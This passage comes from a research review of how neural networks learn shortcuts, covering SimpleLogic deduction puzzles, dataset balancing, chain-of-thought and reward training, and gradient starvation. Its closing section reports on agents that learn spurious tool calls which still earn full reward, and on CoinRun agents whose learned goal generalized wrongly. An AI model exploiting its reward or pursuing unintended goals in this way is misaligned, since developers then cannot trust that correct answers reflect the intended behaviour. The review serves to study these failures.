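Other features predict the label for similar reasons. More facts make more proofs possible. Rules with more conditions allow fewer proofs, because a rule applies only if all its conditions hold. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of holding, a rule with one condition would apply half the time and a rule with three would apply one time in eight.

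The argument about adding rules doesn't directly apply to Label-Priority, where the generator chooses the labels before the rules. But Zhang and colleagues counted the puzzles and found that true ones still became more common as the number of rules grew. The proportion of true puzzles followed a different curve, so a model that had learned the curve from one procedure would make mistakes on puzzles from the other.

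To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data in which half the puzzles at each rule count up to 80 were true. At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. The researchers say that only the model's use of the rule count can explain this drop.

The first model's 7.2-point drop on balanced puzzles is probably not all due to the rule count. Balancing gives more weight to true puzzles with few rules and to false puzzles with many, and these may be harder for any solver. A model trained on balanced puzzles also did worse on them, scoring 94.4% compared with 97.0% on ordinary puzzles. If that 2.6-point drop reflects extra difficulty, about 4.6 points of the first model's drop could be due to the rule count.

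Training on balanced puzzles also raised accuracy on depth-6 Label-Priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. The rule count therefore hurt accuracy, but balancing it closed little more than a quarter of the gap between the two procedures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical features. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model on data with any other feature removed.

### The cost of balancing

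The simplest way to balance a dataset is to discard examples. Zhang and colleagues had 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, of which 7.3%, or about 170, were false. A balanced subset can keep only as many true puzzles as false ones, so 339 would remain in total. Of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules, 6,822 would remain. There would then be twenty times as many 38-rule puzzles as 80-rule puzzles, up from three times as many, and the model would see too few puzzles with many rules.

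To avoid this, the developer has to generate extra puzzles and discard most of them. Let m be the share of the rarer label among puzzles with a given feature. Out of N such puzzles, a balanced subset keeps mN of each label, or 2mN in total. To end up with N balanced puzzles, the developer must therefore generate k times as many as before, where

k = 1 / (2m).

For 80 rules, k is 1 / (2 × 0.073), or about 7. It grows quickly when several features point to the same answer, because the rarer label becomes rarer still. Zhang and colleagues work through one combination:

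| Puzzles with | Share that are true | k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average rule length in a narrow range | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Each factor is a minimum, since some other combination may be more lopsided. Balancing only the rule count, up to 110 rules, would have required more than 100 times the data, or about 56 million puzzles, and 200 hours on a 40-core machine. They stopped at 80 rules, which took 20 hours and covered 90% of the puzzles. They conclude from such figures that removing all the statistical features together is computationally infeasible.

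But these costs come from discarding examples, and a generator can often avoid doing that. *To See the Unseen* (2026) trained transformers on Rule-Priority-style puzzles in which the query was a true adjective with probability 0.5. Suppose the generator draws the facts and rules, works out which adjectives are true, and then flips a fair coin to decide whether to ask about a true one or a false one. For any facts and rules that leave at least one adjective of each kind,

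Pr(true | facts and rules) = 1/2.

The number of rules, the number of facts and the average rule length are then useless as cues, alone or in combination. The argument that more rules mean more true puzzles assumed a randomly drawn query. The generator has to discard only puzzles in which every adjective has the same label. If the developer then selects puzzles by depth, some of the correlation may return.

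The coin flip also leaves cues that involve the query itself, such as how often it appears in the rules, and these can be strong. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) reports that in Rule-Priority data, the number of times the query appeared had a 0.431 correlation with the label, compared with 0.277 for the number of rules.

Vompa and Tammet reduced both correlations by adding a near-copy of each puzzle with the opposite answer. To make a true puzzle false, their program removes facts or rules until the proof fails, then adds others to keep the puzzle about as complex. To make a false puzzle true, it adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another with the same conclusion. Among the altered puzzles, the correlations reversed, to −0.298 for the query's appearances and −0.247 for the number of rules. In the combined data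 they almost cancelled out, at 0.078 and 0.019. Vompa and Tammet caution that a network could still use more complicated features, since a correlation near zero rules out only a simple linear relationship.

### Training a model to write out the steps

BERT had to answer immediately. Current reasoning models usually write intermediate steps first, and this changes what they have to learn.

György and colleagues trained a text-generating transformer on Rule-Priority puzzles, once with only the answers and once with forward chaining written out. Each written step lists the known facts, copies a rule whose conditions they satisfy and adds the new fact. The model trained with these steps scored 100% on Rule-Priority puzzles and 99.9% on Label-Priority ones. The model trained with only the answers did much worse on both.

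This is strong evidence that the BERT result does not extend to every transformer, although Zhang and colleagues wrote that it applied naturally to other neural models. The training data still came from Rule-Priority, with its usual link between rule count and label. But the number of rules doesn't help a model predict which fact comes next, and once the list is complete, the model only has to check whether the query is on it. György and colleagues still consider 99.9% too low, because they argue that deduction should be correct on every valid input and that good average accuracy on a distribution is the wrong goal.

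However, writing out a proof doesn't always prevent the shortcut. *Reasoning in Transformers* also tested proof-writing versions of the language model BART. One did better on other puzzles when its Rule-Priority training data was balanced than when it wasn't, which suggests that it still used the rule count. Another did equally well either way.

Models can also fail when problems get larger. *Faith and Fate* (2023) trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on written solutions to multiplication problems of up to three digits by two. The model solved new problems within that range perfectly but failed on larger ones. This result is compatible with that of György and colleagues, who changed the sampling procedure rather than the problem size. A model may learn the right step but be unable to repeat it reliably more times than it saw in training.

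Takanami and Pehlevan analysed when a learned step can be repeated in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026). Their model learns to fit a straight-line relationship in D dimensions by imitating gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate little by little. It trains on M tasks, each with L data points and K written steps. When D, L and M are all large, it recovers the exact update, and can continue past K steps, if

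M(K − 1) / D > max(1, D/L).

With D = 100 and at least 100 data points per task, the model needs more than 100 tasks if each has two steps, or more than 20 if each has six. Below these thresholds, errors may stay bounded, add up or multiply from step to step. With few data points per task, adding more written steps can at first make long runs worse. The thresholds don't apply to SimpleLogic, because the model is a single simplified attention layer and the task isn't logic. But the results show that a small amount of step-by-step training can produce a procedure that looks right over short runs and fails over long ones.

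### Can a model still answer at once?

Vompa and Tammet asked whether written steps could also help a model that answers immediately. They trained small transformers on Rule-Priority puzzles to produce both an immediate answer and a written derivation. The input for the immediate answer excluded the derivation, so the model couldn't copy from it. Training on both still raised the accuracy of immediate answers on Label-Priority puzzles by an average of 18.9 percentage points.

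Adding the opposite-answer puzzles raised accuracy by another 7.1 points when the model also trained on derivations. Without derivations, the addition made no clear difference on puzzles of the usual size and depth. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on spurious correlations has nothing to learn from once they are gone.

An eight-layer model with all of these improvements still scored about 95% on depth-6 Rule-Priority puzzles and 62% on Label-Priority ones, close to BERT's 95.5% and 57.3%, even though the correlation with the number of rules had nearly vanished. With more layers, up to 128, immediate answers to Label-Priority puzzles became about as accurate as answers with written steps at the depths used in training. On deeper puzzles, answers with written steps were still more accurate.

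These results complicate Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Some of the eight-layer model's errors may come from features that altering the puzzles didn't remove. But more layers helped without any change to the puzzles, so part of the gap seems to arise because shallow networks have difficulty learning several rounds of deduction. The hand-built BERT needed only one layer per round, which suggests that trained models use their layers much less efficiently than the hand-built one.

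### When only the final answer earns a reward

Written derivations are easy to generate for SimpleLogic but not for most tasks. In RLVR, the model writes its own steps, and the verifier usually checks only the answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines whether checking only the answer is enough for a model to learn to reason.

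The puzzle has two separate chains of n points. The model receives a starting point and all the links in arbitrary order, and must name the end of that point's chain. It can do so by writing down one point after another until it reaches an end. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one.

Suppose an untrained model has a 10% chance of jumping to a random place at each step, and that after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts three steps from the rewarded end, it gets there without a jump 73% of the time. It earns the reward in about 86% of attempts, so jumping less often would clearly increase its reward. From fifty steps away, it avoids jumping only 0.5% of the time, and its success rate is 50.3%. Jumping slightly less often would make almost no difference to the reward, so the model gets almost no guidance.

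Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one simplified attention layer that starts with a weak preference for moving forward. If a fixed share of the training puzzles start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the chain from any starting point, and the training time this takes grows roughly with n². The proof also requires all the other puzzles to be long, though their experiments suggest this isn't necessary. If every puzzle needs at least some fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

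They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding it for the right final answer in the required format. All the tests used problems of complexity 15. Training only on problems that hard gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mix of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2% and a mix that stopped at 10 gave 91.6%. Variety alone doesn't explain the improvement, because including easy problems still helped in another experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of hardest problems and the amount of training the same. Training only on very easy problems failed.

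They also used problems with a single chain of dependencies to examine the method the model had learned. In 98 of 100 correct solutions, the model traced the chain back from the requested variable and then calculated forward. Another language model classified the solutions, so the exact number is less certain than the overall pattern.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) creates easy examples from hard ones. In its test task, each step depends on the one before, so a model that guesses almost never reaches a rewarded answer. The method reveals most of a correct solution and has the model complete the last step. Once the model can do that, the method reveals less, and the model learns the step before that.

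A mix of easy and hard problems therefore helps a model find the intended algorithm, but finding that algorithm is different from choosing it over a shortcut. In the two-chain puzzle, no simple feature of the input predicts the right end, because the chains are equally long and the points are in random order. But on SimpleLogic puzzles with 80 rules generated by Rule-Priority, a model can earn the reward 92.7% of the time by answering "true", whatever it writes beforehand. The proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues doesn't cover tasks where a simple feature, such as the number of rules, predicts the answer.

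### Recent reasoning models

Recent models do far better on similar puzzles when they can reason at length. *PrologMCP* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 400 puzzles from PARARULE-Plus, another generated collection of facts and rules. GPT-4.1 with standard prompting scored below 80% at every depth, while the reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.8%. GPT-4.1 reached 100% when it could translate the puzzles into the logic programming language Prolog and have a program solve them, so it had no trouble understanding the puzzles.

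*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on much deeper puzzles, using true-or-false questions in Prolog, half of them true. Several models scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as the best model until depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and then declined.

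These models can handle longer deductions than the six steps in SimpleLogic. Their decline on deeper puzzles could come from a shortcut or from the greater difficulty of those puzzles. Testing the same models on Rule-Priority and Label-Priority puzzles of equal depth and length would help distinguish these explanations.

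## Why training settles on a cue

BERT could in principle solve every SimpleLogic puzzle, but after training it still relied partly on the number of rules. One likely reason is that once a cue has lowered the loss on most examples, learning anything else would lower it only a little more.

### How a cue uses up the error signal

Most classifiers train on *cross-entropy* loss. For one example, this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, the model computes a score s for the right one, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The derivative of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), so each example pushes its own score up in proportion to 1 − p. An example with p = 0.99 pushes fifty times less than one with p = 0.5, where the model is undecided.

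In the 10,000 puzzles from the line-counting program, length gives the right answer for 9,800 and the wrong one for 200. Suppose the model can use two features, one that detects a proof and is always right, and one that measures length.

| | Before training | After learning to count lines |
|---|---|---|
| p on the 9,800 ordinary puzzles | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| p on the 200 exceptions | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Total push from ordinary puzzles | 4,900 | 196 |
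| Total push from exceptions | 100 | 196 |
| Push towards the proof feature (sum) | 5,000 | 392 |
| Push towards the length feature (difference) | 4,800 | 0 |

The push towards the proof feature has fallen by 92%, and half of what remains comes from 2% of the puzzles. Without exceptions, the model could become ever more confident in the line count, and at 99.9% confidence all 10,000 puzzles together would produce a push of only 10. A real network also starts without a proof detector and has to build one through many small changes, all driven by the same shrinking signal.

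*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect. It analyzes a case in which every example of one class has a first feature, only some also have a second, and the other class has neither. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the network learns the rarer feature more slowly and assigns low confidence to an example that has only that feature.

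*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. It still did so with longer training, a different optimizer or standard penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large parameters.

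The paper defines starvation by its end result. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified wide network with two features. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. The 2026 paper also describes evidence that training methods that don't use gradients favour simple rules too, possibly because far more parameter settings implement a simple rule than a complex one. Starvation may therefore be only part of the explanation.

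*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a newer proof about the training process itself. Its inputs are made of d values, each +1 or −1. The right label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. The third value is a cue that usually equals the label. Neither of the first two values predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them, whereas the third helps from the start of training.

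They prove that the network's dependence on the third value grows exponentially fast at first. The network's predictions then become confident, which suppresses learning about the other two values. When trained on as much data as it would need to learn the task without the cue, the network gets almost every example right where the cue holds and almost every one wrong where it doesn't. The proof assumes that exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare as d grows. Preliminary evidence suggests that if their share stays constant, the network eventually learns the task but still uses the cue.

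A network can also ignore a feature that is just as reliable as the one it uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. The networks relied entirely on the simpler feature, the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Using larger networks, adding regularisation and combining several networks made no difference. Researchers call this preference for simple features *simplicity bias*.

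### Predictivity and availability

Since the digit and the photograph were equally reliable, the networks' preference must have had another cause. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary them separately, they generated data as follows:

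1. Choose a label y, either −1 or +1.
2. Draw a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s from normal distributions with means yμ_c and yμ_s, variance 1 and covariance 0.6. The predictivity of each is the probability that its sign matches y, so a larger μ makes it more predictive.
3. Multiply each value by an amplification factor, α_c or α_s, and spread it across 100 input numbers along its own random direction, w_c or w_s. The input is x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s.

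Amplification leaves predictivity unchanged, because multiplying a value by 64 doesn't change its sign. An optimal classifier could simply divide the factor out again.

The best possible classifier would still make some use of the shortcut, since both values carry information about the label. With predictivities of 0.9 for the core and 0.85 for the shortcut, it gives the core value about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than this optimal classifier did. They calculated reliance from a grid of test values, by comparing how closely the answers followed the sign of the shortcut value, z_s, and the sign of the core value, z_c.

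When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more amplified one. With the shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core, they relied on it too heavily even when its predictivity was 0.85. The bias toward the more amplified feature was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones, so it seems to depend on the nonlinear steps that let a network learn complicated rules.

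Hermann and colleagues also analysed a wide two-layer network with a common nonlinearity, using several approximations, and found that it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of α × μ. For the predictivities above, this is the shortcut once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core's. The result gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, so a factor of 1.24 may have no noticeable effect in practice.

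Another simplified model gives a condition for which feature a network learns faster at the start. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the spurious feature leads if

β_s(2r − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and r is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. For the line counter, r is 0.98 and 2r − 1 is 0.96, the same as the ratio of 4,800 to 5,000 in the table. The proof feature would therefore need at least 96% of the line count's strength to keep up. A proof is much harder to extract than a count, so it would probably fall far short.

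In images, a cue's size affects its availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, making the bird larger or removing colour from the background improved accuracy when the background was misleading.

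### How much data the intended rule needs

More examples also mean more exceptions, so a larger dataset can make the intended rule worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to compressing the labels of a dataset. The total cost of a rule, in bits, is

length of the rule's description + N × extra bits per example,

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. An ideal learner would pick the rule with the lowest total.

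Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than line counting. A line counter that is right 98% of the time needs about 0.14 extra bits per puzzle to correct its errors, so the intended rule gives a shorter total description after about 7,000 puzzles. If only one puzzle in a million is an exception, this takes about 47 million puzzles. If there are no exceptions, line counting always gives the shorter description.

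More data can also lead a model to learn worse cues. Marty and colleagues tested this with images of coloured digits that also carried small watermarks specific to the source of the data. Colour was a simple cue, while using the watermarks required memorising many patterns. Their theory predicts that a learner with little data will use colour, one with more will use the digit's shape, and one with more still may use the watermarks if they are predictive enough. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence. Training on endless fresh examples from a generator could therefore stop a model from using a simple shortcut and later lead it to use a more obscure one.

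### Making a cue unreliable early in training

If a network learns available features first, a developer might make the cue useless until the network has learned something else. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks that had to name the shape in images of four shapes filled with four textures. In the paper, *cue precision* is the probability that the texture matches the label. The researchers tested the networks on *conflict* images, in which the shape and the texture indicated different answers.

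When texture was a strong cue throughout training, a small convolutional network scored 89.4% on images whose texture matched the correct answer, but only 5.6% on conflict images, whose texture matched a different answer. It chose the answer that matched the texture on 87.9% of the conflict images. Another copy, trained first on images with random textures, scored 87.7% on the matching images and 81.2% on the conflict images.

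Degrading the images early on worked less well than randomizing the textures. A blurred image can still have a texture that predicts the label, and the blur may also hide the shape.

The benefit didn't last in a second experiment. Park and colleagues overlaid textures on CIFAR-10 photographs of ten kinds of object and trained two networks from scratch. At the start of training, the texture matched the object either 10% of the time (chance level) or more often. The networks then trained on images in which texture strongly predicted the object. The table gives average accuracy on conflict images.

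| Early match between texture and object | Before the second stage | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One pass through the second stage removed most of the advantage. The networks that started with random textures were also not very good at recognising the objects, so they had less to rely on than the network trained on simple shapes. Park and colleagues conclude that developers must keep the cue unreliable throughout training.

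Other tests used pretrained image models with fixed parameters and a new classifier on top. Average conflict accuracy on the photographs was 56.9% at 10% cue precision and 11.4% at 100%. This shows that a classifier can pick up a cue even when the underlying model already represents objects well. It isn't evidence about early training, because only the final classifier learned from the manipulated images.

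### Supervised and preference-based fine-tuning

Developers of language models can choose among several training objectives, and some might be less prone to shortcuts. In a study at the company Scale AI, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of each word in a given correct response.
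- *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model.
- *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) doesn't need pairs. It uses responses marked good or bad and weights gains and losses with a function based on a psychological theory of how people make decisions.

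DPO has no obvious protection against starvation, because its loss is also a cross-entropy, with p as the probability of preferring the chosen response. If every chosen response contains a date and no rejected one does, a model can separate all the pairs by detecting dates.

Shuieh and colleagues planted patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data and fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy, first at 10% and then at 90%, on tests without the planted restriction.

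| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: the chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Document questions: the answer comes late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Document questions: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Arithmetic: all correct answers are from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
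| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |

DPO looks the most stable, but this may be because it changed the models least. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO made one, and SFT's learning rate was about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. DPO's scores on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the planted pattern, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the models. A fair comparison would train models with each method until they had learned the same amount.

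The largest drop, in the first row, also isn't clearly due to a shortcut. A model that always replies "no answer" has copied the most common response in its training data, without using any cue in the document. The second row is a better example, because the position of the answer is a cue. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out that a model learned the pattern, since a correct answer with an unnecessary date still counts as correct.

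Supervised training can fail badly when a cue appears in almost every training example. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper at the ACL language-processing conference, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small models to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one version of the data, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. With this cue in 99% of the examples, accuracy on ordinary text was 49.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and 60.2% for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% when the training data didn't contain the cue.

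A speaker's name placed before each sentence did less harm, and Gemma still scored 84.2% on sentences without the name. Yet probes could easily decode the name from both models' activations, so a model can represent a cue clearly without its answers depending on it.

### Remedies and where they fail

If there are too few exceptions to push the model towards the intended rule, the developer can give them more weight. In the line-counting example, weighting each exception 49 times as heavily would make the 200 exceptions count as much as the 9,800 ordinary puzzles, so length would no longer predict the answer. But the developer has to know which examples are exceptions, and the model may memorise those 200 puzzles because it sees them repeatedly.

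Balancing can even backfire. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. A run succeeded if, at some point, the model solved all 2,048 test problems in which the cue gave the wrong answer.

| Share of training examples where the cue was right | Two-layer model | One-layer model |
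|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 30 runs | 10 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 13 of 30 runs | 2 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 23 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |

Chou and Hoang's explanation uses the same mechanism as gradient starvation. The two-layer model quickly learned the cue, so the examples that fitted it produced little error, and the average exception then affected training at least nine times as strongly as the average ordinary example. A large enough model could learn the real rule from that signal, whereas the one-layer model kept relying on the cue. With balanced data, neither group dominated. The evidence for this account is correlational, and with stronger weight decay, most of the successes in learning the real rule were temporary. Chou and Hoang also tested only balanced data, not reweighting, which aims to imitate it.

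A developer who doesn't know the cue can use another model to look for it. *Just Train Twice* trains a model once, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. This depends on the first model making mistakes, but in Singh's experiment with capital letters, Llama made only seven errors on 10,000 training examples, and the method left accuracy on ordinary text slightly lower than plain fine-tuning did.

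*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) used a very small network as the first model, on the assumption that it could learn only simple cues. The main training then weighted each image by the probability that the small network would misclassify it. The researchers had planted a cue in 30% of the images, and these weights showed with about 91% accuracy which images had it. Weights from a full-sized network were 70% accurate, no better than calling every image cue-free. The main network then did better on images with misleading cues. But the method also reduces the weight of examples that are easy for legitimate reasons, and it would miss a cue too complicated for the small network to learn.

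Other methods change the loss. *Gradient Starvation* proposes *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty on the square of the model's output scores. With this penalty, the model can't keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident, so examples it already gets right still contribute to the gradient. In the two-coordinate demonstration, the penalty restored the curved boundary. It doesn't require knowing the cue, but it encourages the model to use more of the predictive features, including any other spurious ones.

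Singh's regulariser does require that knowledge. During training, it fits one probe for the task label and another for the cue, then penalises the model if its final layer represents them along similar directions. In the capital-letters task, with the cue in 99% of the data, accuracy on ordinary text rose from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. Accuracy also rose for both models on sentence pairs where the cue was word overlap, but not when the cue was the speaker's name, whose direction was already almost unrelated to the label's.

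These gains need independent confirmation. All four are exactly 10.0 percentage points, which would be a remarkable coincidence across two models and two tasks. Without the regulariser, Llama scored 69.6% here but 49.0% in the earlier comparison, though different amounts of training data may explain the gap.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes giving less weight to training examples whose gradients disagree with those from a separate validation set. This could help if the validation set is free of the cue, but a validation set from the same generator will favour the same shortcut.

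None of these methods can identify the intended rule when the cue predicts the correct label in every example. There are no exceptions to reweight, and a small network learns all the examples easily. A penalty may make the model learn a second feature, but the data can't show which of the two the developer intended. In the images that combined digits with vehicles, a network that used only the photograph would fit the training labels just as well as one that used only the digit. To distinguish the two rules, the developer needs examples in which the digit and the photograph point to different labels.

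## Agents that act on cues in their training environments

A classifier that relies on a spurious cue gives wrong answers when the cue misleads. An agent takes a series of actions before it answers, and a cue can determine one of those actions without making the answer wrong. If an agent needlessly searches the web, ignores the results and then solves the problem, a verifier that checks only the answer gives it full reward.

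### A tag that triggers a web search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Spurious Tool Use*. They took 500 factual questions, which a web search usually helps to answer, and 500 math problems from the DeepMath collection, which may call for calculations in Python. In each training run, they added one tag to every question in one group and left the other group unchanged. The tags had no bearing on whether the agent needed a tool.

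Three of the tags suggested searching: a label that looked like an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The other three, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested code.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that could write a search query or some Python code, read the result and continue. Another language model compared the agent's final answer with the known answer. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

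After training, Yang and colleagues gave the agent each test question with and without the tag and calculated

effect of the tag = tool-call rate with the tag − tool-call rate without it.

The table shows how often agents searched the web on math problems after training with a search tag on the factual questions. A positive effect on questions that don't need the tool indicates a shortcut. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that wasn't in the training data.

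| Tag | DeepMath, without → with tag | Effect (points) | GSM8K, without → with tag | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | +19.9 | 0.9% → 40.1% | +39.2 |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | +21.7 | 0.0% → 9.5% | +9.5 |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | +7.7 | 1.2% → 21.3% | +20.1 |

For agents trained on the same questions without tags, the effect was never more than 1.8 points, so the tags didn't trigger searches by themselves.

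Adding the web-index label lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0% on GSM8K and from 54.0% to 53.4% on DeepMath, so a developer who looked only at the answers would probably have missed the shortcut. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 57.4% to 48.8% on DeepMath. The instruction itself probably caused some of the DeepMath drop, because it also lowered the accuracy of an agent trained without tags by about five points.

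The reward failed to prevent this for two reasons. No mathematical problem in training had the tag, so the agent never had a chance to make the mistake. Even if the agent had made the mistake, it would still have earned full reward for a correct answer.

Yang and colleagues also weakened the correlation for the answer-format instruction. When 80% of the tagged training questions were factual, rather than all of them, the effect on DeepMath fell from 21.7 to 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. They trained only one agent per setting, for 30 steps, so the threshold could easily differ in another experiment.

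### Does the agent have to learn the tool first?

Code tags on the mathematical problems had almost no effect. When Yang and colleagues added these tags to factual questions from the same source as the training data, Python use changed by −0.3, +0.7 and +5.2 points. In the last case, Python use also rose by 4.1 points for an agent trained without the tag.

They attribute the difference to what the agent had learned. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematical problems stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that, in the conditions they tested, a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use reliably.

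This is plausibly because training reinforces a tool call in the context of the whole prompt, including the tag. If calling Python doesn't make the agent more likely to answer correctly, training doesn't reinforce the call, so the agent doesn't learn to associate the tag with it.

But the evidence comes from one task the agent learned and one it didn't, and these tasks also differed in subject and tool. Swapping the tags only partly resolves this. Code tags on the factual questions increased needless searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search, so learning the tool isn't enough for a strong effect. The tag also seems to need some prior association with the tool. Search tags on the mathematical problems didn't clearly increase Python use, but this could be because the agent hadn't learned to use Python or because the tags didn't suggest it.

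A better test would use easier problems on which the agent does learn to benefit from Python, then check whether the code tags begin to trigger its use of Python. Without such a test, the broader suggestion that agents become more prone to these shortcuts as they become more capable remains a hypothesis.

### Penalising needless calls

Yang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each tool call. The judge saw the question, the tool and what the agent had entered. It labelled a call necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without the tool. The new reward was

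reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of needless calls.

A right answer after two needless searches therefore received no reward. With this penalty, the effect of every search tag on mathematical problems fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy changed little.

The method depends on the judge correctly identifying which calls this particular agent needs. A small model may have to look up a fact that a larger one has memorised, so a judge that assumes a larger model's knowledge would penalise useful searches. The judge must also ignore the tag, but a language model used as the judge might also associate a web-index label with searching.

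It is also unclear whether the agent learned from the penalty to judge when a search is necessary, or just to search less. The reported results are for mathematical problems, on which it almost never searched after this training, with or without the tag. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would get the same result. Since no mathematical problem in training had the tag, the penalty never applied directly to the mistake that the test measured. The agent's search rate on factual questions would help show which it learned.

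Some environments can score intermediate steps without a judge. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates databases for agents to work in, compares the database with the desired final state after every step and penalises steps that move it further away. This catches an agent that deletes the wrong record and later restores it, but it wouldn't catch a needless search, because searching doesn't change the database.

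### Agents that learned to go right

An earlier example comes from CoinRun, a computer game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates as many levels as the developer wants.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases like this, where an agent remains skilful in a new environment but pursues something other than what the reward was for.

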